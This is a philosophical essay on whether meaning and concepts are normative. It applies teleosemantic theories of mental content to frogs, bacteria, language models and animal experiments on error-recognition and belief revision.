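Allan Gibbard argues in *Meaning and Normativity* (2012) that the concept of meaning is normative, although the facts about meaning are natural. For Gibbard, to say what Ann means by a word is partly to say what she ought to accept, but facts about her dispositions could make the statement true. Similarly, to call a theatre seat the best is to recommend it, but its view and distance from the stage may be all that makes it the best.

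Gibbard thinks that part of what "nothing" means is that people ought not to believe both that snow is white and that nothing is white. He has in mind an ideal ought, which ignores practical reasons for believing both, such as a demon's threat to blow up the world unless they do.

Boghossian replies that the example concerns what people ought to believe, not what any word means. It would show something about words only if believing consisted of accepting sentences in one's own language. He says that infants have beliefs before they learn a language, and that many animals have beliefs without ever learning one. Even an adult who looks round a room forms many beliefs without putting them into sentences.

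If Gibbard is right despite this objection, the normativity of meaning does not prevent machines from meaning something by their words. The claim that a machine means green by "green" would be normative, but natural facts would make it true, and nothing in his view rules out those facts holding of a machine.

### Whether a thinker must have the rules in mind

Many philosophers, including Wedgwood, think that norms are prior to the content of thoughts and help to determine it. Some hold that thinkers follow these norms as rules. In *Against Content Normativity*, Glüer and Wikforss argue that this rule-following view leads either to a regress or to rules that do nothing.

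Suppose that Ann's thought is about green because she is following a rule for the concept green. To follow the rule, and not merely conform to it, she must in some way have accepted it. But accepting a rule is itself a state with content. On this theory, that state has its content only because she is following another rule, which she must also have accepted, and so on. Parents who have the rule in mind stopped the regress about learning, but they can't stop this one, because their thoughts also need to get their content from somewhere.

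If instead Ann has accepted no rule and just thinks in ways that fit one, there is no regress. But the rule no longer explains anything, because we could describe her habits of thought without mentioning it.

*Rules Regresses* examines the premises of this argument and concludes that it is not simply a choice between regress and idleness. It seems that a rule can apply to someone without guiding them. Ice hockey's rule against spearing an opponent with the stick applies even to a player who has accepted the rules and spears someone on purpose. A country's laws apply even to residents who have never accepted them. If the norms of thought are like laws, nobody has to think about them to be subject to them, so the regress never starts.

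The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that this may be the only workable form of the view that norms determine content. Its defenders must still explain what puts such norms in force, since they aren't enacted like laws. If they can, a thinker could be subject to the norms without recognising any of them.

### Three claims and the case against machines

Philosophers who call concepts normative may mean any of three things. Applied to Ann's belief that the tie is green, they are:

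- Her belief has a correctness condition. It is correct if the tie is green and incorrect if it isn't.
- Her belief implies an ought. For example, she ought not to have it if the tie is blue.
- She must be able to recognise that ought. If she could never see that she had a belief to give up, she would not believe that the tie was green.

Hattiangadi, Glüer and Wikforss accept the correctness condition but deny that an ought follows from it. Boghossian accepts the ought for belief, but does not require believers to recognise it. He says only that anyone who understands what a belief is must understand that a false one is defective. This requirement applies to the people who say that the dog believes the cat is in the oak, not to the dog itself.

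Correctness conditions alone give no reason to deny concepts to a language model. If the model has a state that represents a tie as green, that state is correct or incorrect, but whether it has such a state is a separate question.

A sceptic who thinks that language models have no concepts might argue that beliefs imply oughts, that there is nothing a language model ought to do or think, and that it therefore has no beliefs. But when people say that a program has no obligations, they usually mean that it would be silly to blame it. It would be just as silly to blame a baby for a false belief, yet the baby's belief is still defective. To show that the norm of truth can't apply to a program, the sceptic would have to argue that norms apply only to those who can recognise them.

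Anyone who argues that machines lack concepts therefore has to claim that having concepts requires recognising something, though not necessarily that one ought to think in a certain way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists Davidson among the critics of the idea that belief is by nature normative, yet he held that believers must understand that their beliefs can be false. A sceptic about language models could follow him and require only that a model be able to recognise when it is wrong.

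This demand need not lead to a regress, because a child like Nell can develop the ability to recognise mistakes at the same time as the ability to think the thoughts that might be mistaken.

The sceptic must still explain why a creature that never recognised a mistake could not have concepts. Boghossian raises a problem that might provide a reason. When Ann looks at a green tie in good light and calls it "green", her grasp of the word's meaning justifies her in using that word and not "red". He thinks she must be aware of this justification, and that the really difficult problem about meaning is how her understanding can provide it. He suggests that she has something like an intuition that the word fits. To use this against language models, a sceptic would have to show that they have nothing like this intuition, and that a speaker without it would lack the concept green, not just a justification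 for using the word.

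## Standards of correctness from biological function and learning

Ruth Millikan, who studied with Sellars, holds that a creature can be wrong even if it never recognises a mistake. On her view, the standard of correctness comes from biology. A heart that stops pumping has failed, because hearts are for pumping blood, and Millikan thinks a brain state can fail in a similar way. Philosophers call theories of this kind teleosemantics.

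According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004), most teleological theories of mental content take a thing's function to be what natural selection, or some similar process, selected things of its type for. The heart's function is to pump blood rather than to make a thumping noise, because animals have hearts today as a result of earlier hearts pumping blood. A part can therefore have a function it cannot perform. A pineal gland too damaged to secrete the hormone melatonin still has the function of secreting it.

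### The frog and the pellet

A frog shoots out its tongue when something small and dark moves past. Suppose it snaps at a lead pellet that an experimenter flicks past it. If the frog's visual state represented whatever causes it, the state would mean "fly or pellet" and would be correct when a pellet caused it. Every apparent mistake would count as correct in the same way, because whatever caused the state would be among the things it represents.

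Millikan avoids this result by looking at how frogs came to have such states:

1. Selection: ancestral frogs whose tongues responded to these visual states caught food and left descendants.
2. Function: the mechanism that moves the tongue therefore has the function of feeding the frog, and the visual system has the function of sending it signals it can use.
3. Normal conditions: on the occasions when the mechanism fed those ancestors, there was food where the signal placed it. Millikan writes "Normal" with a capital letter for the conditions in which a mechanism did the work that explains why it still exists.
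4. Error: the signal represents what has to be there for the tongue to feed the frog in the Normal way, which is frog food. A pellet isn't food, so the signal is wrong.

Normal conditions need not be the usual ones. Beavers slap the water with their tails to warn of danger, and other beavers dive. Even if most slaps were false alarms, a slap would still mean danger, as long as enough beavers had escaped death by diving at true alarms. So the account distinguishes what is correct from what usually happens.

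An error also doesn't require a fault in the animal. The frog's eye and tongue worked just as they did in its ancestors, and only the circumstances differed. The theory's defenders don't claim that the frog ought to have acted differently. They regard functional norms as descriptive, so they can agree with the critics who accept correctness without obligation.

### What the bacteria's magnets indicate

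In Fred Dretske's version, a state represents whatever it has the function of indicating, and it misrepresents when it fails to perform that function. He tested this account against the example of ocean bacteria that need to avoid oxygen. They contain tiny magnets that line up with magnetic north and so guide them down to low-oxygen sediment. If someone holds a bar magnet near them, they swim up into oxygen-rich water and die.

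Whether this is a mistake depends, as Dretske saw, on how we describe the function of the bacteria's magnets. The magnets are wrong if their function is to indicate where there is little oxygen, but right if it is to indicate the direction of the local magnetic field, which the bar magnet changed. Selection does not decide between these descriptions, because the magnets helped earlier bacteria find the sediment by lining up with the field. A second sense would not decide between them either. If the bacteria could also detect dim light, we could say that their inner state indicates "magnetic north or dim light".

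In 1986 Dretske answered that only a creature that can keep learning new signs of the same thing represents that thing determinately. A rat might learn to recognise spoiled food by its smell, then by its colour, and later by its kind of container. No fixed list of signs covers everything that might come to trigger the rat's state, but the state's function is still to detect spoiled food.

A critic can reply that the rat has learned only a few signs by any given day, so on that day those signs can be listed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that philosophers still dispute whether learning solves the problem. Requiring learning also implies that senses which work from birth can't misrepresent anything, which is hard to believe. By 1988 Dretske seems to have dropped the requirement for content in general, though he still thought that content can explain what an animal does only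 if learning is involved.

Whether or not learning several signs determines what the rat represents, it can also give the rat grounds for correcting itself. If some food smells fresh but has the wrong colour, the rat's signs conflict, as John's two looks at the tie did. A bacterium with one magnet has no such grounds, because it has no second sign that could conflict with the first.

### Fly, food or small dark thing

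Millikan says that the frog's state represents food. Karen Neander, another leading defender of teleosemantics, thought it represents something small, dark and moving, because this is what the frog's visual system evolved to respond to. If she is right, the state was correct about the pellet, and the frog's failure to get food was not due to misrepresentation. *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things* defends a different answer from Millikan's.

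Both "food" and "food or pellet" fit the responses of ancestral frogs, since the small dark things that moved around their ponds were mostly food. But a history of selection also includes the effects of those responses. No pellet ever fed a frog, so "food or pellet" does not explain why the mechanism survived. Kripke's sceptic would need a more contrived alternative than "quus", such as "food until the year 2050", which also describes everything that has ever fed a frog. Millikan can say that the date played no part in feeding anything. That is a good answer, but like Lewis's, it relies on some properties being better suited to explanation than others.

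Millikan's appeal to what fed the frog can also seem to make the meaning of the frog's state too specific. A diseased fly would not have helped an ancestral frog, and neither would a healthy fly with a crow standing beside it, so the state might seem to mean "food that is not infected, with no crow nearby". Millikan replies that it could mean this only if the visual system were sensitive to some sign of all that, and there is no such sign. Small dark movement is a sign of food, but not of whether a crow is nearby.

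Paul Pietroski invented a harder case. The kimu are colour-blind until a mutation gives some of them a brain state that responds to red. These kimu enjoy being in this state, so every morning they climb the nearest hill to see the red of the sunrise. Predators hunt in the valley at dawn, and the mutation spreads only because it keeps its carriers out of their way. On Millikan's theory, the state represents a place without predators, not red.

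Defenders can accept this and say that everyday judgments about what an animal sees don't settle what its states represent, just as people can recognise water without being experts on what it is. Still, the kimu are drawn to the colour and know nothing of the predators, so anyone explaining why they climb would mention red.

These cases show that a history of selection can leave open which standard applies, and that philosophers who agree about the history can disagree about whether a particular response was an error. But the frog can still be wrong. If pressure on its eye made it snap at nothing, its state would be wrong on both Millikan's answer and Neander's.

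### A duplicate without a past

In 1987 Davidson imagined lightning striking a dead tree in a swamp and, by coincidence, turning it into an exact copy of him. The Swampman walks to Davidson's house, greets his friends and seems to write philosophy. But it has no ancestors and has never learned anything. If functions come from selection or learning, its heart isn't for pumping blood and none of its other states has a function either, so it has no thoughts.

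Many philosophers take this as a refutation. Davidson himself accepted that the Swampman means nothing by its words, because it has never encountered the things they seem to be about. Defenders of teleosemantics can again compare content with water. A liquid that looked and tasted exactly like water but had a different chemical composition would not be water. They can add that the Swampman would soon begin to learn and so acquire functions.

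The comparison with water is weaker than it looks, because water's composition explains how it behaves. The Swampman will behave just as Davidson would have, despite their entirely different histories. Davidson's history explains why he has his states, but not what they will make him do next. Someone who attributes thoughts to predict behaviour, as Dennett does, therefore has no reason to treat Davidson and the Swampman differently.

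### What training selects in a network

Language models do have a history, but it may not be of the right kind. Stevan Harnad asked in 1990 how anyone could learn Chinese from only a Chinese-to-Chinese dictionary, where every definition leads only to more symbols. A network trained on text seems to be in the same position. Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière reply in *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2026, first circulated in 2023) that a model's internal states can still be about things outside language, regardless of how people interpret them. They require that the state carry information about something in the world, and that a history of selection have given it the function of carrying that information.

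A 2025 draft of *The Vector Grounding Problem* grants that the meaning of a word like "and" may be fixed by its role in inference, but holds that links among words are not enough to fix the meaning of words for things in the world.

They think language models meet the first condition indirectly, because the models learn from text written by people whose dealings with the world shaped what they wrote. Similarly, most of us have never been near enriched uranium, but we can talk about it because others have told us about it.

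The second condition is harder to meet because pretraining rewards a network for predicting the right token, which is a standard within language. Coelho Mollo and Millière therefore rely mainly on the later stage of training. In their simplified example, judges rank the model's answers only by how truthful they are. Suppose one pattern of activity in the network occurs with mammals and another with fish, and this difference helps the network give true answers. Training will preserve and strengthen the difference because it helps in this way, and the mammal pattern thereby gains the function of carrying the information that an animal is a mammal. If the network then produces the fish pattern for a whale, it misrepresents the whale, much as the frog misrepresented the pellet.

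Evolution acts on many frogs, whereas this training adjusts a single network. But some philosophers already accept that learning in one brain can give states functions, and in both evolution and training, a state plays its current part because playing that part helped before.

More tentatively, Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that pretraining may sometimes be enough by itself. Their main example is Othello-GPT, a network trained only to predict moves in records of the board game Othello. It developed internal states that encode whether each square is empty or holds a piece belonging to the current player or the opponent. When researchers changed the state for one square, the network's predictions changed to moves that would be legal on the altered board. Millière and Buckner add that later work found many local, sometimes conflicting rules in the network, and no single consistent procedure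 for tracking the board. A record of the board produced by such rules can still be wrong about a square.

Researchers can also look for such errors in ordinary language models. In an example from Millière and Buckner, a model writes a plural verb after a singular subject. A researcher trains a simple program to read from the model's activity whether it has registered the subject as singular or plural. If the reading is "plural", she shifts the activity towards "singular" without changing anything else. If the model now writes the right verb, the "plural" state probably caused the error. The experiment shows what the state does, but the researcher still needs a theory of what the state is for before she can call it wrong.

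Coelho Mollo and Millière accept that whether a network's states represent anything depends on its history. If a network's weights were set at random and happened to match those of a trained model, the two networks would give the same answers, but the random one's states would represent nothing. In 2024 Jumbly Grindrod objected that pretraining accounts for most of what makes these models impressive, so it would be odd if a fairly marginal stage of training made the difference between being about something and being about nothing. Coelho Mollo and Millière answer that how impressive a system is has little to do with whether its states have content, since some very simple animals have states with content and a complicated machine might not.

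### Whether training selects for truth or for approval

Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*, agrees that only a link between representations and the world would solve the problem, but denies that Coelho Mollo and Millière have solved it. One reason for doubt is that the judges reward answers they believe to be true. If most of them wrongly believe that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon, training will favour that answer. It is then unclear whether training selected for states that carry information about the Wall or about what the judges think, because the network has access to the facts only through the judges, just as the bacteria have access to the sediment only through the magnetic field.

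The 2025 draft calls traditional worries about exactly what a state represents misguided once we treat theories of content as scientific explanations. That doesn't help us decide whether the answer about the Wall was an error or a success. Dretske's appeal to many signs of one thing is more useful. If one judge relies on memory, another looks things up and a third runs the program the model wrote, the correctness of the answers may be all that their verdicts have in common. How far this holds depends on how the developers trained the particular model.

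*Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* (2026) proposes that a system's functions depend on what people use it for, not on its history. A chatbot that a company deploys to answer factual questions has the function of answering them, however it was trained, and the function of each part of the network is whatever it contributes to answering them. The engineers need not know what the parts do. For example, Roman concrete lasts well in seawater because minerals in it form tiny plates that resist cracking. The Romans didn't know this, but the minerals still had that function because the Romans wanted durable concrete. The paper argues that this approach suits researchers who study the insides of networks, since they mostly want to know why a model fails at what people now use it for.

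On this proposal, the chatbot is plainly wrong about the Great Wall, whatever the judges rewarded. The network with random weights would also acquire functions as soon as someone deployed it. But its states would then be about things only because of people's purposes, like the states of Dennett's coin machine. Coelho Mollo and Millière wanted to show instead that a model's states are about things independently of how people interpret them. Both accounts can be partly right, because a state could have one function from training and another from use. It might then be correct by one standard and incorrect by the other.

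Even if training gives a model's states content, that content may not match any human concept. In a blog post about the paper, Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that models may track features that matter for prediction or reward but that people have no words for. A state that mostly occurs with red things might therefore have a function other than carrying the information that something is red, and researchers could mistake it for the concept red.

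### An error the frog cannot notice

Suppose the frog swallows the pellet and snaps at the next one. A biologist can assess the frog by a standard that comes from its history. She hasn't chosen the standard to suit herself, as someone does who calls a lump of iron a poor detector of damp. Selection has also shaped the frog towards that standard, as learning has shaped Dretske's rat towards its own. On this account, then, both animals are answerable in the first two ways. The account also improves on an appeal to feedback alone, because it gives a reason for saying which standard the feedback favoured.

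A follower of Sellars can agree with all of this. Sellars himself explained the bees' dance by selection without crediting bees with concepts. His follower would say that the frog is wrong by a standard it has no access to. It doesn't take back its own response or fault other frogs for theirs. A follower of Kant would add that the frog has made no judgment. Its state doesn't belong to a family of claims that exclude or support each other, so none of its other states could count against "food here".

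Millikan and Dretske can answer that recognising mistakes is a further ability, which also has a history and a function. A rat that falls ill after a meal and then avoids that food has a mechanism for revising its responses, which natural selection presumably favoured because it does this. With enough such mechanisms, an animal might compare information from its senses and discard whatever fits worst with the rest. The Kantian will say that adjusting to a bad result is not yet recognising that one was wrong. But if recognition consists in noticing conflicts and resolving them using other evidence, it could have developed from simpler functions like these. The account would then explain how the third way of being answerable arose, but not why having a concept should require it.

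Coelho Mollo and Millière claim much less than this for language models. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) asks why their result matters if it isn't evidence of understanding. Coelho Mollo and Millière compare a model's states to nerve cells in the visual cortex, which represent edges without knowing anything about edges, and they regard content as at most a first step towards understanding. The training algorithm corrects the model, so the model can acquire states with correctness conditions without ever detecting an error itself. For example, a model that represents whales with its state for fish is wrong about whales, even if it keeps saying that whales are fish whenever users correct it.

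## What experiments on animals show about concepts

The frog that snaps at one lead pellet and then at the next shows no sign of noticing its mistake. Experiments can help answer whether any animal notices its own mistakes. Psychologists have given animals much harder tasks than the frog's, from sorting photographs to giving up a belief when the evidence for it is undermined. The results are hard to interpret, since an animal may do the right thing only because it was rewarded for doing so before. Each result therefore has to be compared with what the simplest habit could have produced.

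### Pigeons, photographs and a talking parrot

In 1964 Richard Herrnstein and Donald Loveland reported that pigeons could pick out photographs of people. They used five pigeons and more than 1,200 colour slides of varied scenes. The people in them might be near or far, dressed or undressed, in a crowd or half hidden. Pecking a key earned grain only if the slide contained a person. The pigeons came to peck much faster at slides with people, including slides they had never seen. Herrnstein, Loveland and Cable (1976) note that other laboratories replicated the result, and they went on to teach pigeons to pick out trees, water and one particular person.

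The pigeons might simply have memorised the slides. Pigeons can memorise hundreds, since William Vaughan and Sharon Greene later taught some to sort 320 slides that had been divided at random. Memory alone can't explain success with new slides, but a pigeon could peck at a new picture because its patches of colour resemble those in many pictures that earned grain. Herbranson et al. (2017) point out that with realistic photographs it is not always clear what a successful animal has learned. Pigeons also fail at some distinctions that people find obvious. After 49 sessions, they had not learned to sort drawings by whether a dot lay inside a closed curve.

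A pigeon can pick out people without being able to tell when it has made a mistake. If it pecks at a scarecrow and gets no grain, it will peck less at scarecrows. This feedback shapes the bird's behaviour towards a standard, but the experiment could not detect whether the bird also recognised its mistake.

Alex, an African grey parrot trained by the psychologist Irene Pepperberg, did much more with words than Brandom's parrot. In an experiment she published in 1987, an experimenter held up two objects, such as a green wooden triangle and a blue wooden triangle, and asked "What's same?" or "What's different?" Alex had to answer with the name of a category: colour, shape or "mah-mah", his word for material. He answered correctly about three-quarters of the time, compared with the one-third expected from guessing, and did at least as well with objects not used in his training.

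Alex had to say in what respect two things were alike, so a general impression of likeness would not have been enough. He also had to listen to the question, since "colour" is the right answer for the two triangles only if someone asks what is different. A person who sat with her back to him repeated what he said, to guard against wishful hearing. His answers are close to a response to difference as such, which Kant denied to the dog that tells meat from bread. But the evidence comes from one bird with years of training, and the test did not show whether he would have seen anything wrong with calling two things both the same colour and different colours.

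### Finding food by elimination

The Stoic philosopher Chrysippus told of a dog that chases a rabbit to a three-way fork in the path. The dog sniffs the first path and the second, finds no scent, and runs down the third without sniffing. It seems to have reasoned that the rabbit took one of the three paths and didn't take the first two, so it must have taken the third. According to *Do chimpanzees reason logically?* (Engelmann, Haux and colleagues, 2023), Chrysippus himself eventually decided that the dog was doing something simpler.

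Call (2004), in *Inferences about the location of food in the great apes*, gave a similar problem to 12 chimpanzees, 8 gorillas, 6 orangutans and 4 bonobos. He hid food in one of two cups, then either showed the apes that the other cup was empty or shook the empty cup, which made no sound. As a group, the apes chose the cup with the food, although they had neither seen nor heard it there. The test with the silent cup is more interesting, because silence is evidence that a cup is empty only if food would have rattled in it. Call's control tests counted against the possibilities that the apes just liked noisy cups, disliked any cup that was shaken silently, or learned the trick during the study.

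An ape could still succeed by avoiding the empty cup without thinking about the other one. Engelmann and colleagues reject this explanation because of a variation in which the ape watches someone hide an apple in one cup and a banana in the other, then sees a person with the apple. The ape never sees an empty cup, but it goes to the cup with the banana. Call's *The "avoid the empty cup" hypothesis does not explain great apes’ responses* also argues against the explanation, using tests with three cups.

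A subtler alternative is that the ape thinks "maybe here, maybe there", rules out one place and goes to the other, without ever concluding that the food must be there. Engelmann and colleagues tested this with chimpanzees at a sanctuary on Ngamba Island in Uganda. With two cups, 16 chimpanzees chose correctly in 95 per cent of trials. Fourteen of them then faced three cups and two pieces of apple. One piece went into a single cup, and the other was hidden in one of a pair. The single cup was certain to hold apple, while each cup in the pair had a 50 per cent chance. The chimpanzees chose the certain cup in 51 per cent of trials.

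The animals picked the certain cup half the time, more often than the 33 per cent expected if they had picked one of the three cups at random. But they might have guessed which cup of the pair held the apple and treated the guess as fact. They would then have had no reason to prefer the certain cup to the one they had guessed, and would have picked it half the time.

In another test, the experimenters hid one piece of apple in each of two pairs of cups, then showed that one cup was empty, so its partner had to contain apple. The chimpanzees chose the partner in 48 per cent of trials, compared with 29 per cent for the same cup when the four cups did not form pairs, so they were not merely avoiding the empty cup. Engelmann and colleagues still doubt that the chimpanzees were reasoning with anything like "or" and "not". They suggest that seeing one cup empty may raise the animal's estimate of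 the chance that the other cup in the pair contains apple, which would link the two cups without logic.

### Knowing that one might be wrong

An animal that can recognise its mistakes ought to be able to tell when it is guessing. Hampton (2001), in *Rhesus monkeys know when they remember*, tested two monkeys for this ability. A monkey saw a picture on a screen, and after a delay had to find it among several others to earn a favourite food. On some trials, before the choices appeared, it could decline the test and take a less attractive food instead, while on others it had to take the test. The monkeys were more accurate on the tests they chose to take than on those they had to take. When Hampton left out the first picture, so that there was nothing to remember, they declined more often.

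The monkeys decided whether to take the test before they saw the choices, so they couldn't have been reacting to a hard-looking set of pictures. They also did better on chosen tests than on compulsory ones after the same delay, which a learned habit of declining after long delays would not explain. Something about the state of their memory on each trial must have influenced the decision.

Monkeys can also rate an answer after giving it. *Are there Metacognitivists in the Fox Hole?* describes an experiment by Kornell, Son and Terrace in which monkeys touched one of two symbols after each answer in a memory test. One symbol brought a large reward if the answer was right and nothing if it was wrong, while the other brought a small reward either way. The monkeys chose the risky symbol more often after correct answers than after errors.

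None of this requires the monkey to think that its answer might be false. It could learn to respond to a faint memory by taking the safe reward, much as a car responds to low fuel by turning on a warning light. The cue would be inside the animal, but the learning would be ordinary. Hampton's design rules out most explanations based on outside cues, but it doesn't rule out this one.

Jones and Call (2024), in *Chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) recognize that their guesses could be wrong*, came closer by testing whether an animal's confidence depends on its evidence for a choice. They tested 12 chimpanzees at Edinburgh Zoo, nine of them in the first experiment. Each chimpanzee chose one of two cups, one of which hid a grape, and could then swap its cup for half a grape in plain view. All nine chimpanzees in the first experiment swapped more often when they had not seen where the grape went. So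 chimpanzees do not simply treat their guesses as fact, which makes it less likely that doing so explains the three-cup result.

In the last experiment, the chimpanzee chose a cup without having seen the grape go in, and then the experimenter showed it what was in the other cup. When the other cup was empty, the grape had to be in the chosen one, and no animal took the half grape in more than a third of trials. When the other cup held the grape, the chosen one had to be empty, and every animal took the half grape in more than half of trials. Six of the nine chimpanzees individually gave statistically clear results. An earlier version of the experiment had produced no clear difference for the group as a whole, although one male, Velu, chose correctly all 24 times.

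These chimpanzees chose one cup, then gave it up because of what they learned about another. Outwardly, at least, this looks like correcting a mistake. Jones and Call leave open whether the animals deduced where the grape was or adjusted a probability, and no cup experiment has yet distinguished between the two.

### When the evidence itself turns out to be bad

In the cup experiments, the animal learns where the food is or isn't. A person can also learn that her reason for a belief was poor, as Ada did in the storeroom when Ben mentioned the red lamp. In a study published in *Science* in 2025, Hanna Schleihauf, Jan Engelmann and colleagues tested whether chimpanzees can do the same.

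Researchers worked with groups of between 15 and 23 chimpanzees at Ngamba Island, according to 404 Media's *Chimps Are Capable of Human-Like Rational Thought, Breakthrough Study Finds*. In the first two experiments, a chimpanzee got a clue that food was in one container and chose, then got a clue that it was in another and chose again. Seeing the food was a strong clue, and hearing it rattle was a weak one. The chimpanzees switched far more often when the second clue was the stronger one. An animal that always followed the latest clue would have switched regardless of the order of the clues.

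A fixed preference for certain clues could explain that, since seeing food may attract a chimpanzee more than hearing it. In another experiment, the researchers therefore compared a second shake of the same box with the sound of another piece of food dropping in. The chimpanzees were more likely to change their minds after the new sound. This could mean that they can tell new evidence from repetition, or that they get bored with a noise they have already heard.

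The most telling experiment undermined a clue without offering a new one. *Rational Belief Revision in Chimpanzees* (2026), an abstract by the researchers, describes the design, which they used with 22 chimpanzees. After a chimpanzee had chosen a box because it rattled, the experimenter took out either a stone or a leaf. A stone explains the rattle, so the noise is no longer a reason to expect food, whereas a leaf leaves the noise unexplained. In the visual version, the chimpanzee had seen food through blurry glass. The experimenter then revealed either a screen with a picture of an apple glued to it or a clear screen, which left the original view as good as before.

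The chimpanzees switched to the other box more often after the stone than after the leaf, and more often after the picture than after the clear screen. The leaf is a good control because it is as inedible as the stone, so disappointment at seeing something inedible can't explain the difference. The clear screen is a weaker control, since a flat picture of an apple might put off a hungry chimpanzee while clear plastic would not. But the effect was about the same in both versions, which makes a separate explanation for each less plausible.

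An association could still produce the result if the chimpanzees had learned over repeated trials that boxes with stones in them don't hold apples. An animal's behavior the first time it meets the stone is therefore better evidence than its average across trials. Without such learning, the animal has to connect the stone with the rattle and the rattle with the apple, which is hard to describe as a simple habit.

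Engelmann puts the chimpanzee's thought into words for 404 Media: it used to believe there was food in the box because it heard the food, and the stone "defeats my evidence". The experiment supports the weaker claim that the chimpanzee's expectation of food depends on what caused the noise, and falls when the cause turns out to be a stone. This leaves open whether the chimpanzee also thinks of the rattle as its reason. Scientific American's *Chimps Can Weigh Evidence and Update Their Beliefs Like Humans Do* contrasts reflecting on evidence with the "unreflective responsiveness" of an amoeba that follows chemical signals to food. The chimpanzees do far more than the amoeba, but they could do so without having the thought Engelmann describes.

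Other species have done less well on a related test. *Nonverbal Rationality?* tested two-year-old children, dogs and pigs with one person whose signals reliably showed where a reward was and another whose signals were misleading half the time. It reports that all three groups responded to unreliability unselectively, though to different degrees. The children's results are a reason not to infer from such a response that an animal has no beliefs, because few people would conclude that about a two-year-old.

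### What four philosophers would make of this

Sellars returned to animals late in his career, in *Mental Events* (1981). He accepts that they represent the world, and even that their representations can have something like the form of a sentence, picking out a thing and characterising it. He distinguishes Humean from Aristotelian representational systems. In a Humean system, one representation leads to another by association, as when a dog hears the lead jingle and expects a walk. An Aristotelian system also represents the logical relations, using elements that function like "if", "not" and "all", so it can represent the fact that a jingling lead means a walk.

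Sellars allows animals more here than he did in 1962, when he claimed that thinking begins with a jump to a new level. Experimenters can also look for the difference between his two kinds, and the three-cup task comes close to testing for it. Sellars would probably say that chimpanzees are Humean. But the chimpanzees may be doing something that fits neither kind. An animal that lowers its estimate of the chance that one cup holds food when it sees food in another is tracking how two possibilities depend on each other. That is more than one idea calling up the next, but it may still involve nothing like "or".

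Susan Hurley thought philosophers had asked for too much generality. In *Animal Action in the Space of Reasons* (2003), she argues that animals can act for reasons within limited areas, which she calls islands of practical rationality. One example is Sheba, a chimpanzee Sarah Boysen trained to use numerals. When Sheba pointed to one of two dishes of sweets, another chimpanzee got that dish and she got the other. Sheba kept pointing to the dish with more sweets. When Boysen replaced the sweets with numerals, Sheba pointed to the smaller number and got the larger reward. She had a reason to point to the smaller amount in both cases, but she could act on it only when the sweets were out of sight.

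Hurley's idea fits the uneven results with cups better than an account on which an animal either reasons or doesn't. But a small enough island is hard to tell from a well-trained habit. If Sheba could use the trick only with these numerals and these dishes, there would be little point in saying she acted for a reason. Hurley requires some flexibility within the island: the animal must be able to pursue the same goal by different means and use the same means for different goals.

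Elisabeth Camp, in *Putting Thoughts to Work* (2009), adds that a thinker must be able to use a concept when nothing in front of it calls for that concept. Herrnstein and Loveland's pigeons did not have to do this, because they responded to people only when pictures of people appeared. But Engelmann and colleagues mention experiments in which chimpanzees chose the right tool for a problem that was out of sight in another room, so they had to keep the problem in mind while they looked at the tools. Camp thinks this independence comes in degrees, and planning with a tool is a fairly modest case, since the chimpanzee is still thinking about food that it wants soon.

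Her test is about how freely an animal can use a concept, not whether it can correct itself. The two may be connected, because an animal that has left the cup can reconsider its choice only by thinking about a cup it no longer sees. But an animal could in principle plan well without ever revising anything.

Hans-Johann Glock takes a position between philosophers who deny all thought to creatures without language and those who regard animal thought as much like ours. He holds that animals can have simple thoughts, those they can express in what they do. A dog can think that its owner is at the door, but nothing it does could express the thought that its owner will be back a week from Thursday. Glock also separates saying what an animal thinks from saying which concepts it has. We can report that the dog thinks the cat is in the oak without supposing that the dog has the concept of an oak.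 On his view, an animal has concepts only if it sorts things deliberately and can make and correct mistakes in doing so, and reacting to things reliably is not enough.

Colin Allen had similarly suggested in 1999 that we have good grounds to credit an animal with a concept if it can tell the relevant things apart, detect some of its own errors, and learn from them to do better. This makes self-correction a test that doesn't require speech. The pigeon experiments provide no evidence about whether pigeons detect their own errors, but the chimpanzees that gave up a chosen cup come close to meeting that condition.

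### Whether animals hold one another to anything

A chimpanzee that corrects itself would not satisfy Brandom unless it also held others to standards. Nobody has found evidence of this in animals as clear as the three-year-olds' protests at the puppet.

Chimpanzees follow local customs. In the Taï forest in Ivory Coast, neighbouring communities prefer different hammers for cracking the same nuts, and females who move to a new community adopt its preference. But a newcomer might copy her neighbours because it helps her get nuts, or because she copies what most others do. If the others objected when she didn't conform, that would suggest a norm. In an experiment by Katrin Riedl and colleagues (2012), dominant chimpanzees cut off a thief's access to food it had stolen from them, but not to food it had stolen from a third chimpanzee, even a relative. That looks like retaliation rather than enforcement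 of a rule about theft.

Kristin Andrews, Simon Fitzpatrick and Evan Westra (2024), in *Human and Nonhuman Norms*, think researchers have started from too narrow an idea of a norm. They begin with patterns of conformity that a community maintains by social means, whatever psychological processes are involved. They set out six psychological and social dimensions along which these patterns can vary, so researchers can ask which parts of human norms another species shares instead of whether it has norms. They describe the evidence for norms in other animals as only suggestive, and they argue that many of the mechanisms behind human norms are probably older than our species.

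The framework is a sensible guide to research, but it doesn't settle Brandom's question. A community could maintain a pattern because its members get angry at anyone who breaks it, without anyone treating the breach as a mistake. The adults who hit a false caller in the story about early humans maintained a pattern in this way.

In a more direct comparison, O'Madagain and colleagues tested how apes and children respond to disagreement about facts (*Great apes and human children rationally monitor their decisions*). They used boxes with lenses that made a reward look larger or smaller from different sides. Apes and five-year-olds who got conflicting views looked in from above before deciding, according to the review *Metacognition in nonhuman primates*. When a partner instead pointed to the other box, three- and five-year-olds tended to check again, but chimpanzees ignored the disagreement.

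Chimpanzees may take more notice when they can see that the other animal knows something. *Rational Belief Revision in Chimpanzees* describes a newer test in which a chimpanzee chose first and a competitor then made the opposite choice. The first chimpanzee changed its choice more often when only the competitor had evidence than when only the first chimpanzee did. The statistical support was much weaker than in the other experiments. Also, a chimpanzee that uses a rival as a source of information is no more holding it to a standard than a person reading a thermometer is.

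### Degrees, but not on one scale

Gradual improvement is compatible with a sharp boundary, just as water cools gradually and then freezes. A follower of Sellars could say that animals come gradually closer to thinking, but that thinking begins only when a creature represents logical relations or takes part in criticism.

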